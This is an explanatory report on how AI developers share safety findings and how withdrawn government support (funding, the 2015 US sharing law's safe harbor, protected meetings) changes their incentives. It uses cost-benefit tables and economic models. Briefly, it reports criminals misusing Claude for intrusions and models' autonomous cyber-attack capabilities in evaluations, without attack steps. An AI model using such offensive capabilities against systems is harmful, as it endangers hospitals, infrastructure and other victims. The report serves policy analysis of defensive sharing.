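# What happens to AI safety information sharing when a government partner withdraws

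## What AI developers find, and why they may not share it

AI safety information sharing is the exchange of knowledge about the dangers of AI systems among AI developers, governments, researchers and the organizations that an attack or accident would harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build the most capable models, known as frontier models. They test these models before release and monitor how customers use them afterwards, so they often learn of a danger before anyone else.

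Much of the safety information sharing by AI developers in the United States is voluntary. In 2023 leading developers promised the White House to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A promise to "work toward" sharing commits a company to very little. Company policies can be just as loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on sharing because the developer said in its framework only that it "may" or would "aim to" tell outsiders what it found.

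The other party to such an arrangement is often a government body, which may supply money, legal protection, a place to meet or technical expertise. How much it matters if that body leaves depends on what the companies know and why they would share it.

### Three kinds of finding

A vulnerability finding is knowledge of a flaw in software, or in an AI system, that an attacker could use. Early in 2026, Anthropic used its model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the source code of the Firefox browser for vulnerabilities. In two weeks the model found 22, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in all, and Mozilla fixed most of the issues in Firefox 148. Only Mozilla could ship the fixes to Firefox's hundreds of millions of users, and until it did, sharing the findings more widely would mostly have helped attackers. A flaw in an AI model may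 matter to other developers too. A jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, may also work on a competitor's model, which the competitor would then need to fix.

A misuse finding identifies the accounts using an AI system to do harm, their methods and their targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that programmers had left in the code. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. At an energy company, the intruders claimed they could control the current in people's home car chargers. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but it could not change the victims' passwords,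 arrest anyone, or stop the group from signing up with a rival developer. It says it contacted authorities, industry partners and victims, who could take those steps.

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something that could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has done it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. By September 1, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

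A patch cannot fix a result like that. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Government agencies could test the model independently, operators of hospitals or power grids could speed up their own repairs, and rival developers could check whether their next models had the same ability. The public could at least debate whether the release should go ahead. The same round of testing also found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI began disclosing to the software's maintainers.

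Industry terms don't match these exactly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have had a voluntary sharing agreement since March 2025. The agreement covers "threats", but only in the sense of unauthorized access to AI models or manipulation of them, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). That probably includes the ShinyHunters affiliates' theft of AI access keys but not their break-in at an airline, even though Claude helped them with it.

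### Bodies that receive and pass on findings

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a body through which organizations in one sector, such as banking or electricity, exchange warnings about threats. Members report what they have seen, and the center analyzes the reports and sends out warnings with recommended tools, according to the Center for Internet Security's *What Is an ISAC?* ISACs are private-sector bodies that grew out of a 1998 presidential directive, which encouraged infrastructure owners to create them and envisaged that they would also pass government warnings to companies. The National Council of ISACs, which coordinates them, says it has 28 member organizations and that most ISACs can issue warnings and take incident reports around the clock.

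An advisory council brings company representatives and officials together for periodic meetings. Its members discuss the risks to a sector, plan joint work and tell the government what industry thinks, but the council doesn't usually run a warning service. A company will say more at these meetings if it can describe a weakness without the press reporting it. In the United States, that confidentiality depends on the law. Committees that advise federal agencies must normally open their meetings and papers to the public, though some councils have been exempt.

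An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Britain's, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), dates from 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems within about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In one test, UK AISI gave models a 32-step attack to carry out on a simulated company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. The US counterpart is CAISI, a testing center in the Commerce Department. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes that institutes share some material with foreign counterparts by default, judge other material case by case, and keep the rest for partners they trust strongly, because a careless exchange could leak dangerous capabilities or damage relations with the developers whose secrets they hold.

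### The developer's decision

Suppose a developer has a finding and a possible recipient, and weighs only its own interests. It will share if

F + R > L + D + C + G + K

where every term is an amount of money that the developer itself gains or loses. L, D, C and G are expected losses, meaning the chance of the loss multiplied by its size.

- F is the value of the fix to the developer: safer software on its own machines, fewer criminals on its service, public credit. The gain to everyone else may be far larger, but it doesn't enter the sum.
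- R is return information, which is whatever the recipient sends back: warnings, test results, analysis, or notice of what it did. Mozilla helped Anthropic understand which results deserved a bug report, and Anthropic adjusted what it sent.
- L is the expected loss from lawsuits. Customers may sue over data in the shared material, or someone may object under antitrust law that competitors are exchanging information. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists antitrust concerns, liability and contract terms among the legal barriers that need work. A safe harbor, a legal rule that shields a party from specified liability if it acts within stated conditions, lowers this term. Congress wrote one for cybersecurity information into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (from here on, the 2015 sharing law).
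- D is the expected loss from public disclosure, if the finding gets out through a leak, a theft or a records request. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, recount a case from January 2003. The security firm NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting internet security problems, of passing its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors. NGSS then cut its ties with the center.
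- C is the expected loss from rivals' gains. A detailed jailbreak report may reveal how a company's safeguards work, and a capability test may reveal how good its next model is.
- G is the expected loss from adverse government action: a fine, an investigation, a lost contract or a blocked release that follows from what the developer disclosed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in sharing exposes companies to reporting requirements, they "will rationally limit what they share".
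- K is the cost of preparing the material. Three Anthropic researchers validated the first Firefox bug before the company reported it, and by the time they had submitted it Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla's team said that small test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches were key to trusting the reports. Somebody has to produce all of that.

Developers say they worry about several of these losses. The Frontier Model Forum names regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability as the fears that erode sharing. It represents companies that would benefit from more legal protection, and it gives no figures for any of the three, so its list is better evidence of what companies complain about than of how much each concern matters.

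The balance also depends on the kind of finding. Firefox isn't Anthropic's product, so the main burden of reporting its flaws was preparation time, and the company gained some credit. The Astra result concerned OpenAI's own unreleased model. OpenAI published it, citing transparency, even though doing so gave regulators a reason to act and showed rivals roughly how far the company had got. The inequality can account for that decision only if F includes reputation or principle.

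The decision whether to share can be close. In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers that a criminal group has used its model to break into hospital billing systems, and considers telling a government agency that can warn other hospitals.

| Term | Invented estimate | Same case, higher legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| F, value of the fix | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| R, return information | $250,000 | $250,000 |
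| **Total gain** | **$550,000** | **$550,000** |
| L, lawsuits | 2% chance of $5 million = $100,000 | 5% chance of $5 million = $250,000 |
| D, public disclosure | 5% chance of $2 million = $100,000 | $100,000 |
| C, rivals' gains | 10% chance of $500,000 = $50,000 | $50,000 |
| G, government action | 1% chance of $10 million = $100,000 | $100,000 |
| K, preparation | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$470,000** | **$620,000** |
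| **Decision** | Share (ahead by $80,000) | Keep quiet (behind by $70,000) |

Only the chance of a lawsuit has changed, from 2% to 5%, and the decision reverses once that chance passes 3.6%. A government partner could cause the same reversal without any change in the law. If the agency lost its analysts and R fell from $250,000 to $150,000, the developer would be $20,000 worse off for sharing, even at the original legal risk. Had F been $5 million, neither change would have altered the decision. The loss of a partner should therefore most reduce the sharing of findings that were already barely worth sharing.

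The table leaves out the effects on the hospitals. The developer in the right-hand column keeps quiet to avoid losing $70,000, even if the warning would have saved the hospitals $8 million.

### Free riding

That gap between private and public gain leads to free riding. Each firm benefits from what the others share but bears the burden of sharing its own findings, so any one firm does best by receiving information and sharing none. If every firm does this, no information is shared.

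Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, put this into a mathematical model. Two firms each protect one set of data. Firm 1 spends x₁ on security and passes on a fraction θ₁ of what it learns, anywhere from 0 to 1; firm 2 spends x₂ and passes on θ₂. Firm 1's chance of a breach depends on x₁ and on θ₂x₂, the part of its partner's effort that reaches it. More of either lowers the chance, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Each firm chooses its spending to minimize

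(chance of a breach × loss from a breach) + its own spending.

Gordon and colleagues deliberately leave rivalry out of their model, so a breach at one firm neither helps nor hurts the other. The firms in the model also face no lawsuits, leaks or government penalties over what they share, and preparing the material costs them nothing. Every term on the right-hand side of the inequality is therefore zero.

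If the sharing organization can force both firms to share, both are better off. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the firms would spend 10 and 8 units on their own. When firm 1 has to pass on a quarter of what it learns and firm 2 half, their combined spending drops from 18 to about 13, and each is as safe as before. The pair would do best, however, with combined spending close to 15. They spend less than that because each firm stops once another dollar would save it less than a dollar, ignoring the benefit to its partner. Under other assumptions about how risk responds to spending, sharing makes the firms safer, or slightly less safe because they cut their own budgets so much. Their total costs fall in either case.

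When each firm can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium that Gordon and colleagues find is no sharing at all. An equilibrium here is a pair of choices that neither firm would change on its own. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 needs less security of its own and cuts its spending. Firm 1 then has less to learn from firm 2, so sharing more has raised firm 1's own costs. Firm 2 can reason the same way.

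Since the firms in this model face no legal risk, even a perfect safe harbor would give them no reason to share. They need a payment or a rule that makes sharing worthwhile. Gordon and colleagues sketch a scheme in which the sharing organization charges each member for the other members' actual losses and pays it a fixed subsidy. The organization would have to know every member's risks and losses, which would be hard for a voluntary group. Their real-world evidence was thin, as they admit, but it was consistent with the model. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC.

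Gal-Or and Ghose add rivalry back to the model and find that it increases sharing. Two firms with competing products each decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. A firm that shares may lose customers if the information leaks. Sharing also makes customers more confident in the rival's product. The stronger demand leads the rival to raise its price, which lets the first firm charge more as well. Up to a point, the firm gains more from weaker price competition than it loses from leaks.

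In this model, a firm shares and invests more when its partner shares more, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model it would do less. Firms share more when they are larger and when customers can switch more easily between their products. They never share everything, and they share less than would be best for firms and customers together. An ISAC that coordinated its members to maximize their joint profits would bring sharing closer to that level, but Gal-Or and Ghose want the law to stop members from using its meetings to fix prices.

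The hopeful result depends on one assumption, that customers think better of a firm when its rival shares information. If they think worse of it, sharing falls to zero here too. Either reaction is possible with AI developers. Buyers may well feel safer with both products after two companies pool their jailbreak reports, but news of a dangerous capability in one company's model might put buyers off the other's.

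Neither model is based on data about what firms share, and both papers call for studies to collect it. A prediction of zero sharing is too pessimistic, at least for the largest AI developers. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that member firms had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks under their agreement. The report gave no quantities, so outsiders can't tell how much the six companies held back.

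## What counts as a government partner withdrawing

A government partner withdraws when it stops providing money, legal protection, a protected place to meet, expert staff or information in return, if people relied on that support when deciding whether to share. This applies whatever the partner's motives and whether or not it had the right to stop. A contract that ends on schedule counts as a withdrawal if the other side had good reason to expect a renewal.

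### What each kind of support does

Federal money usually goes to the body that collects reports, so losing it affects the companies that send them only later, when the body cuts analysts and sends fewer warnings. This lowers R, the return information in the sharing inequality. The body can delay these effects by spending its savings. After federal cuts in 2025, the Center for Internet Security paid for some services to state and local governments itself, and then planned to raise the $1 million or more a month they needed from membership fees, according to Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap*. A fee affects who joins, but it doesn't enter the inequality for a single finding, because a member pays it whether or not it shares.

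When a safe harbor expires, the risk of lawsuits over sharing information rises the same day. Preparing information to share also takes more work, because lawyers have more to check. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, predicted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* (2025) that companies would go back to legal reviews lasting months or years. After a review that long, a warning about criminals who are active now would come too late to be useful.

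Losing a protected place to meet raises D (public disclosure). A former CISA official explains in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that an exemption from federal advisory committee law let industry councils meet officials without public notice. The exemption never shielded the councils' records from freedom of information requests, so D was above zero even while it applied. The loss can come without warning. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), published on March 13, ended eight bodies effective March 7.

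Expert staff tend to leave gradually. In September 2025 Errol Weiss, chief security officer at the health sector's ISAC, told Bloomberg Government that fewer officials were around and that those who remained took part less. This lowers R, and may also lower F (the value of the fix) if nobody is left to act on a report.

A government partner can stop sending information back overnight, and those who share with it may not notice for a while because they don't know what they would have received. CISA's free Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service passes technical signs of attacks, called indicators, from computer to computer. In 2022 one federal agency stopped contributing, and the number of indicators in the federal feed fell by 99%, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector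 general (DHS OIG). SC Media reported that the agency had security concerns.

In the invented hospital case, the developer came out $80,000 ahead by sharing. Any single change worth more than that reverses the decision.

| What the partner removes | Term that changes | How quickly | Where the hospital decision reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | R falls | Months, once savings run out | R below $170,000 (from $250,000) |
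| Legal protection | L rises, and K with it | The day the law expires | Chance of a lawsuit above 3.6% (from 2%) |
| Protected meetings | D rises | The day the exemption ends | Chance of disclosure above 9% (from 5%) |
| Expert staff | R falls, and perhaps F | Gradually | F + R below $470,000 (from $550,000) |
| Return information | R falls | At once, though senders notice later | R below $170,000 (from $250,000) |

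Several small losses can together stop a developer from sharing, even if none would do so alone. Suppose R falls by $50,000 and the chance of disclosure rises from 5% to 7%, which costs another $40,000. The developer would still share after either change alone, but after both, sharing would leave it $10,000 worse off. Officials who end several kinds of support one at a time could truthfully call each cut minor.

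### Reorganization, new missions and secrecy

In a reorganization, the same people get the same support from a different office, with no gap long enough to change what they do. Officials' labels aren't enough to show whether this has happened. NASA called the end of its astrophysics committee a "restructuring" because it had merged several committees into one, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*. Amanda Hendrix, a former member of another NASA committee, said NASA's leaders could hear almost directly from scientists under the old structure but no longer can.

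Whether a change counts as a withdrawal also depends on how quickly a replacement follows. According to JD Supra's *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*, a week after DHS ended CIPAC, the legal framework for closed government-industry meetings, CISA told its members it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name". If CISA had done that within weeks, the change could fairly be called a reorganization. But DHS didn't announce the replacement, ANCHOR-CI, until almost sixteen months later, so this was a withdrawal followed by a replacement.

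A partner that changes its mission may keep its staff and budget but want different information. When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in 2025, Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and said the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Such a change becomes a withdrawal only when a particular kind of work stops, and only for the people who used that work. In a letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna cited reports that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). A business choosing among those models would lose information it could have used, but a developer that wanted a cyber test of its own model would not.

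Moving work into secret channels also affects people unequally. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models, subject to nondisclosure terms. Developers in such an arrangement may be better off, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA) and a lower risk of leaks, while those outside it may get nothing. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework, a source told Fortune (2026), and in September the White House still hadn't published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework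 for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government can therefore withdraw from small developers while working more closely with large ones.

### Hard cases

**A law lapses while the agency still accepts reports.** The staff, meetings and warnings stay the same, and only L rises. The legislature has withdrawn legal protection, and the agency can't shield a company from a lawsuit by continuing to accept its reports. The lapse may also lead the agency to close its reporting service if enough companies stop sending reports. CISA told DHS OIG that it had no near-term plan to close AIS if the 2015 sharing law expired. But its officials also said they would then review the service's value, taking into account its cost of about $1 million a month and a likely fall in the volume of reports.

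**An institute keeps its contracts but stops publishing.** A developer under contract may lose nothing, since its results can come back privately. CAISI's agreements, for example, support information sharing and testing in classified environments, according to a May announcement by its parent agency, NIST (2026). The developer might even prefer silence, which keeps its test results from rivals. Everyone without a contract loses the results. Senator Ted Budd (2026) urged the White House to let CAISI publish, arguing that open findings help later researchers. The institute has therefore withdrawn only from the public. Developers may send it as many findings as before, but nobody then passes the lessons on.

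**An agency receives a finding and then acts against the sender.** Suppose a developer reports a dangerous capability and the agency blocks the model's release. The agency still supplies everything it did before, so it hasn't withdrawn, but G (adverse government action) has risen. In the hospital case, the developer stops sharing if the chance of a $10 million penalty rises from 1% to more than 1.8%. Other developers will hear about it and revise their own estimates. The case would count as a withdrawal if the agency had made a binding promise not to use reports this way, because breaking the promise removes a legal protection. The agency may still have been right to act, since blocking a dangerous release could be worth more than the reports it loses later.

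A company may report safety concerns about another company. Amazon, for example, took concerns about safety at Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The risk of government action then falls mainly on the company the report is about, which had no say in the decision to share.

### Why withdrawal might cause harm

The argument that withdrawal makes people less safe has four steps.

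1. Developers share partly because a government partner lowers the cost of sharing or raises the return.
2. Withdrawal removes that help.
3. Nothing replaces it in time.
4. Developers therefore share less, and harms occur that sharing would have prevented.

Supporters of the 2015 cybersecurity information sharing law mostly come from industry and from current or former government cybersecurity posts. A coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress to extend the law's legal protections, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*. Carole House, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, told Bloomberg Government that losing the protections would be "devastating". Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, credited the law with increasing trust and speed, even as the administration cut the agency. These are forecasts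 and endorsements, several from people whose organizations benefit from the law, and they concern cybersecurity in general rather than AI developers.

For AI developers, the best support for step 1 comes from an article in Just Security. It reports that employees of some leading developers often say, off the record, that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason they don't collaborate more on security. Legal risk therefore seems to hold sharing back. But the same evidence suggests that these companies never had legal protection they felt able to rely on, so there was none for a government to withdraw.

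Step 1 fails for any finding that a developer would share anyway, or would never share. Step 2 is close to true by definition, though someone still has to show that senders used the support. Step 3 depends on dates and on whether a replacement serves the same people. The dates support the argument in the case of meetings. *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, counts more than a year without a formal framework. Of the two claims in step 4, the one about harm is much harder to prove, because it requires identifying an attack that a warning would have stopped, and companies don't disclose which warnings they decided not to send.

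### The case that little was lost

**The administration says the bodies it ended were redundant or ineffective.** Asked about the many federal advisory committees it had closed, the White House said they "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", Michigan Public reported. *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners* (Friedman, 2025) reports that an official statement on the eight DHS bodies, which included CIPAC and an AI Safety and Security Board, said CIPAC had "fulfilled its purpose". A CISA spokesperson told StateScoop that cutting funding for two information sharing centers would save about $10 million a year and "eliminate redundancies". CISA (2025) said it would offer grants, free tools and expertise directly to state and local governments.

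This argument has some merit, because governments accumulate overlapping committees and every meeting takes time from people who would otherwise be fixing problems. Companies that lost CIPAC's councils could still work with separate collaboration centers at CISA, the Energy Department and the NSA. The former CISA official writing in CyberScoop, who worked with the councils for more than a decade, says their membership could be stagnant and the quality of their advice varied.

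But that official also says that none of the three centers did what the councils had done. DHS didn't assess any single body in its notice, and the White House didn't explain why it had closed particular committees. One of them, on long COVID, had never met, so it had no record to judge. DHS later built a successor to CIPAC, which fits better with the view that the old design was poor than with the view that CIPAC's purpose was fulfilled. The CISA spokesperson also said that the discontinued work "no longer effectuates department priorities". That is a different claim from redundancy, which would mean that somebody else is doing the work. Perhaps nobody will take up work that is only a low priority.

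The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to the view that private groups can do a government partner's job, perhaps better, given its warning about reporting requirements. A private channel doesn't include a regulator, which should keep G low. The Forum's agreement also covers advances in capability, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The IT sector's ISAC offers nondisclosure agreements and anonymity, and its director, Scott Algeier, told Bloomberg Government he hoped that engagement would continue without the 2015 sharing law. CyberMaterial reports that leaders of ACI, a private infrastructure coalition, say they can also help.

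Algeier and ACI's leaders claim only that they can carry on, and Algeier concedes that some companies may find sharing too risky. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, told CyberMaterial that industry groups on their own lack government intelligence and antitrust immunity. Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI's cyber division, says that sharing mainly benefits small hospitals and companies that can't buy every security tool. A group of large developers has less reason to look after these organizations, so it may not serve those that benefit most from sharing.

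Voluntary sharing never delivered much. The best evidence is from DHS OIG, whose figures show that AIS had 304 participants in 2020 and 105 in 2024. Half of the 2020 participants had left by 2021, before the large federal contributor stopped. The 2015 sharing law was in force the whole time, so legal protection clearly wasn't enough to keep participants. The number of indicators recovered to more than 10 million in 2024, but a single company supplied 89% of the public feed and 83% of the federal one.

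Other evidence is more favorable. A joint review by several inspectors general found sharing under the law adequate, though with barriers, according to Mondaq. The AIS participants who responded to DHS OIG called the service useful, but they were only 10 of the 135 it approached, and satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. Counts of indicators are also a poor measure of value, because one report of a dangerous capability could matter more than a million suspicious internet addresses.

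Some people who think voluntary sharing is weak want the government to do more. Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, expect voluntary sharing between AI labs and the government to fall short as transparency becomes more burdensome. They want Congress to fund CAISI properly and the White House to prepare a plan for mandatory sharing in case voluntary sharing fails.

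## Legal safe harbor: the 2015 US sharing law and its lapses

The 2015 sharing law protects companies from lawsuits and some other penalties when they pass technical information about cyberattacks to the government or to each other. Sharing is voluntary. The law has lapsed twice since September 2025, and the lapses offer a rough test of whether companies stop sharing when they lose legal protection.

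### What a company may share

Congress protected two kinds of information. The first is the cyber threat indicator, which is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of the following:

- probing of a system in search of weaknesses
- a vulnerability, or a way of exploiting one
- a way of defeating a security control, such as a password check
- a way of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
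- the signals an attacker uses to control hijacked machines
- the harm from an incident, including what kind of data the attacker took
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it

The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), from the inspector general of the intelligence community, summarizes the law's definition of a cybersecurity threat. A threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that only violate consumer terms of service. The second exclusion matters a good deal for AI companies.

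The second kind is the defensive measure, which is a technique, device or procedure that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability, such as a filter rule that blocks a known malicious email. Congress excluded measures that damage other people's systems, so a company gets no protection for sharing a plan to hack its attackers.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information and remove any that it knows identifies a specific person and that isn't directly related to the threat. It may use software to do this. In their guidance for companies, CISA (2024) and the Justice Department give the example of a phishing email. The sender's address and the malicious link can stay in, but the recipients' names should normally be removed. The check adds to K, the cost of preparing the material.

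Privacy was one of the main worries when Congress debated the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The worry seems not to have come true. For 2023 and 2024, IC OIG reported no case in which the agencies shared unrelated personal information, and no known harm to anyone's privacy.

### What the protections add to ordinary law

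Many companies already shared threat information before 2015, and they could probably have defended the practice against a legal challenge. The 2015 law mostly removed the need for that defense by setting explicit rules.

| Protection | Ordinary law | What the 2015 law adds | Term it lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | A customer can sue over shared data, and the company has to defend itself | Courts must promptly dismiss a suit over sharing that followed the law | L |
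| Antitrust | Competitors may exchange information if they don't harm competition, but someone can challenge them | Exchanging indicators, defensive measures or help against a threat is not a violation | L |
| Public records | An agency can withhold confidential business information, but may have to defend that in court | Federal and state disclosure laws don't reach the shared material | D |
| Legal privilege | A company that gives its lawyers' confidential analysis to an outsider usually loses the right to keep it out of court | Giving it to the federal government as part of an indicator doesn't forfeit that right | L and D |
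| Regulatory use | A regulator can act on what a company tells it | No US government body may use the material to regulate or punish lawful activities, though it may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules | G |

The protection from lawsuits depends on where the information goes. A company can share with another company through any channel, but to be protected when it shares with the federal government, it must use the process DHS runs, which includes AIS, a web form and email. There are exceptions for follow-up messages and for a regulated company talking to its own regulator. If a developer emailed a software flaw directly to CAISI, which isn't part of DHS, the records, privilege and regulatory-use protections would still apply, but this law wouldn't shield the developer if a customer sued over the disclosure. An industry body can submit information for its members, as the Congressional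 Research Service notes, so a developer doesn't need its own connection to DHS.

On paper, the 2015 law appears to have changed less in antitrust than in other areas. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already issued a policy statement saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But the law's antitrust exemption also binds private plaintiffs, which a policy statement does not. Competitors still can't use the exemption to fix prices, divide up markets or exchange plans for future competition. A jailbreak report would probably not violate those limits, but a test result describing an unreleased model comes close to revealing a competitor's product plans.

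The limit on regulators covers only the material a company shared, so an agency that learns the same facts through its own investigation can still act on them. Officials may also use shared indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud and espionage, and to respond to specific threats of death or serious harm.

At best, these provisions remove some reasons not to share, but none of them affects R, the information received in return, or C, the loss from rivals' gains.

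### Two lapses and a run of extensions

Congress gave the law a ten-year term. It expired on September 30, 2025, as the government headed into a shutdown, and has faced a series of deadlines since then.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The law lapsed | None |
| November 12, 2025 | A stopgap spending bill revived it | January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It lapsed again for a few days, until Congress passed a larger spending package | September 30, 2026 |
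| September 1, 2026 | The House cleared another stopgap bill | December 11, 2026 |
| December 8, 2026 | House lawmakers introduced a bill that would extend it again | None until it passes |

The September bill had broad support. The Senate passed it 90 to 6, according to CBS News' *Senate approves bill to fund government into December*, and Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) describes an easy vote in the House. But these were votes on keeping the whole government open, and the sharing law's extension was only one part of the bill. The December bill also combines an extension of the law with government funding, which would run through March 19, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). The House hadn't yet voted on it when he wrote, three days before the deadline.

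The dates of the extensions allow for only two lapses, though Matishak counts "a handful" in two years. The first lasted six weeks and the second less than a week.

Congress preserved the law's protections for anything done or obtained under it before it expired, so a lapse doesn't expose a company over what it shared earlier. Protection is uncertain for information shared during the lapse. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill during the 2025 shutdown that would have made the liability protections retroactive (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A company's lawyers would be unwise to advise it to rely on retroactive protection.

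Some protection survives any lapse. Agencies can still withhold confidential business information, the 2014 antitrust statement still stands, and a 2002 law protects information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily submit to DHS. AIS can probably keep running too, since the Congressional Research Service reports that DHS was already building it under other legal powers before Congress passed the 2015 law. Companies sharing with each other lose the most protection, because the 2002 law covers only submissions to DHS.

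### Senator Paul's objection

The law has support in both parties and from the Trump administration, whose cyber officials have asked Congress to extend it without changes. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He says he will support a long-term renewal if Congress adopts his amendment making it illegal for the government to pressure social media companies to restrict speech. He is angry about CISA's efforts during the Biden administration to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

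Peters accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency, which is easy to do because both are called CISA. The text of the law favors Peters. Congress excluded protected speech from the definition of a threat, so a company could not report a post about vaccines under the law. The inspectors' findings on personal information also give no sign that agencies used the law that way.

Even if the law itself is not at fault, a popular bill with a deadline gives Paul leverage to get the rule he wants about how officials may contact platforms. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the Biden administration denied that CISA's work had limited speech and said the work had ended anyway. The Trump administration boasts of having cracked down on it. If the practice is over, a ban would barely restrict the agency, and Paul can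 fairly say that only a statute would bind the next administration. Meanwhile, his holding out hurts companies that had nothing to do with the dispute.

On November 1, 2026, 35 industry groups led by the Business Roundtable asked congressional negotiators to put a ten-year extension of the law in the annual defense bill. They wrote that AI systems can now find and exploit vulnerabilities "at machine speed", which leaves defenders less time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack. Sharing therefore has to be fast, and the groups believe it can be only if companies are certain of their legal position.

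The first half of that argument is sound. If attackers need hours instead of weeks, a legal review lasting several days does far more damage than it did in 2015. The second half assumes that lawyers are the main cause of delay, which may be true for a hospital making its first report but not for a security firm that shares thousands of indicators a day by machine. The passages that Starks quotes also don't address Paul's point about speech, so the two sides are largely arguing about different things.

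The House put the ten-year extension in its version of the defense bill, but the Senate didn't. The matter may be settled after the Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. Matishak reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's bill for a ten-year extension without changes, is expected to replace Paul as chair.

### What happened to sharing during the lapses

In May 2026, after both lapses, the Congressional Research Service warned that without the law's explicit permissions, companies may be less willing to share information and the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". It cited no drop in sharing from either lapse.

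The inspectors general publish the main official counts of information sharing, and the latest counts stop at the end of 2024, nine months before the first lapse. Sharing could therefore have fallen by 10 or 20 percent in the autumn of 2025 without anyone noticing.

The best available observation comes from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. In October 2026 he told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. His remark is more believable because he wants Congress to renew the law and so had a reason to emphasize any damage. But it doesn't prove that legal protection is unimportant, because the law was out of force for only about seven weeks of the year he was describing. His members had also joined an alliance formed to share information, and most of them probably expected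 Congress to revive the law.

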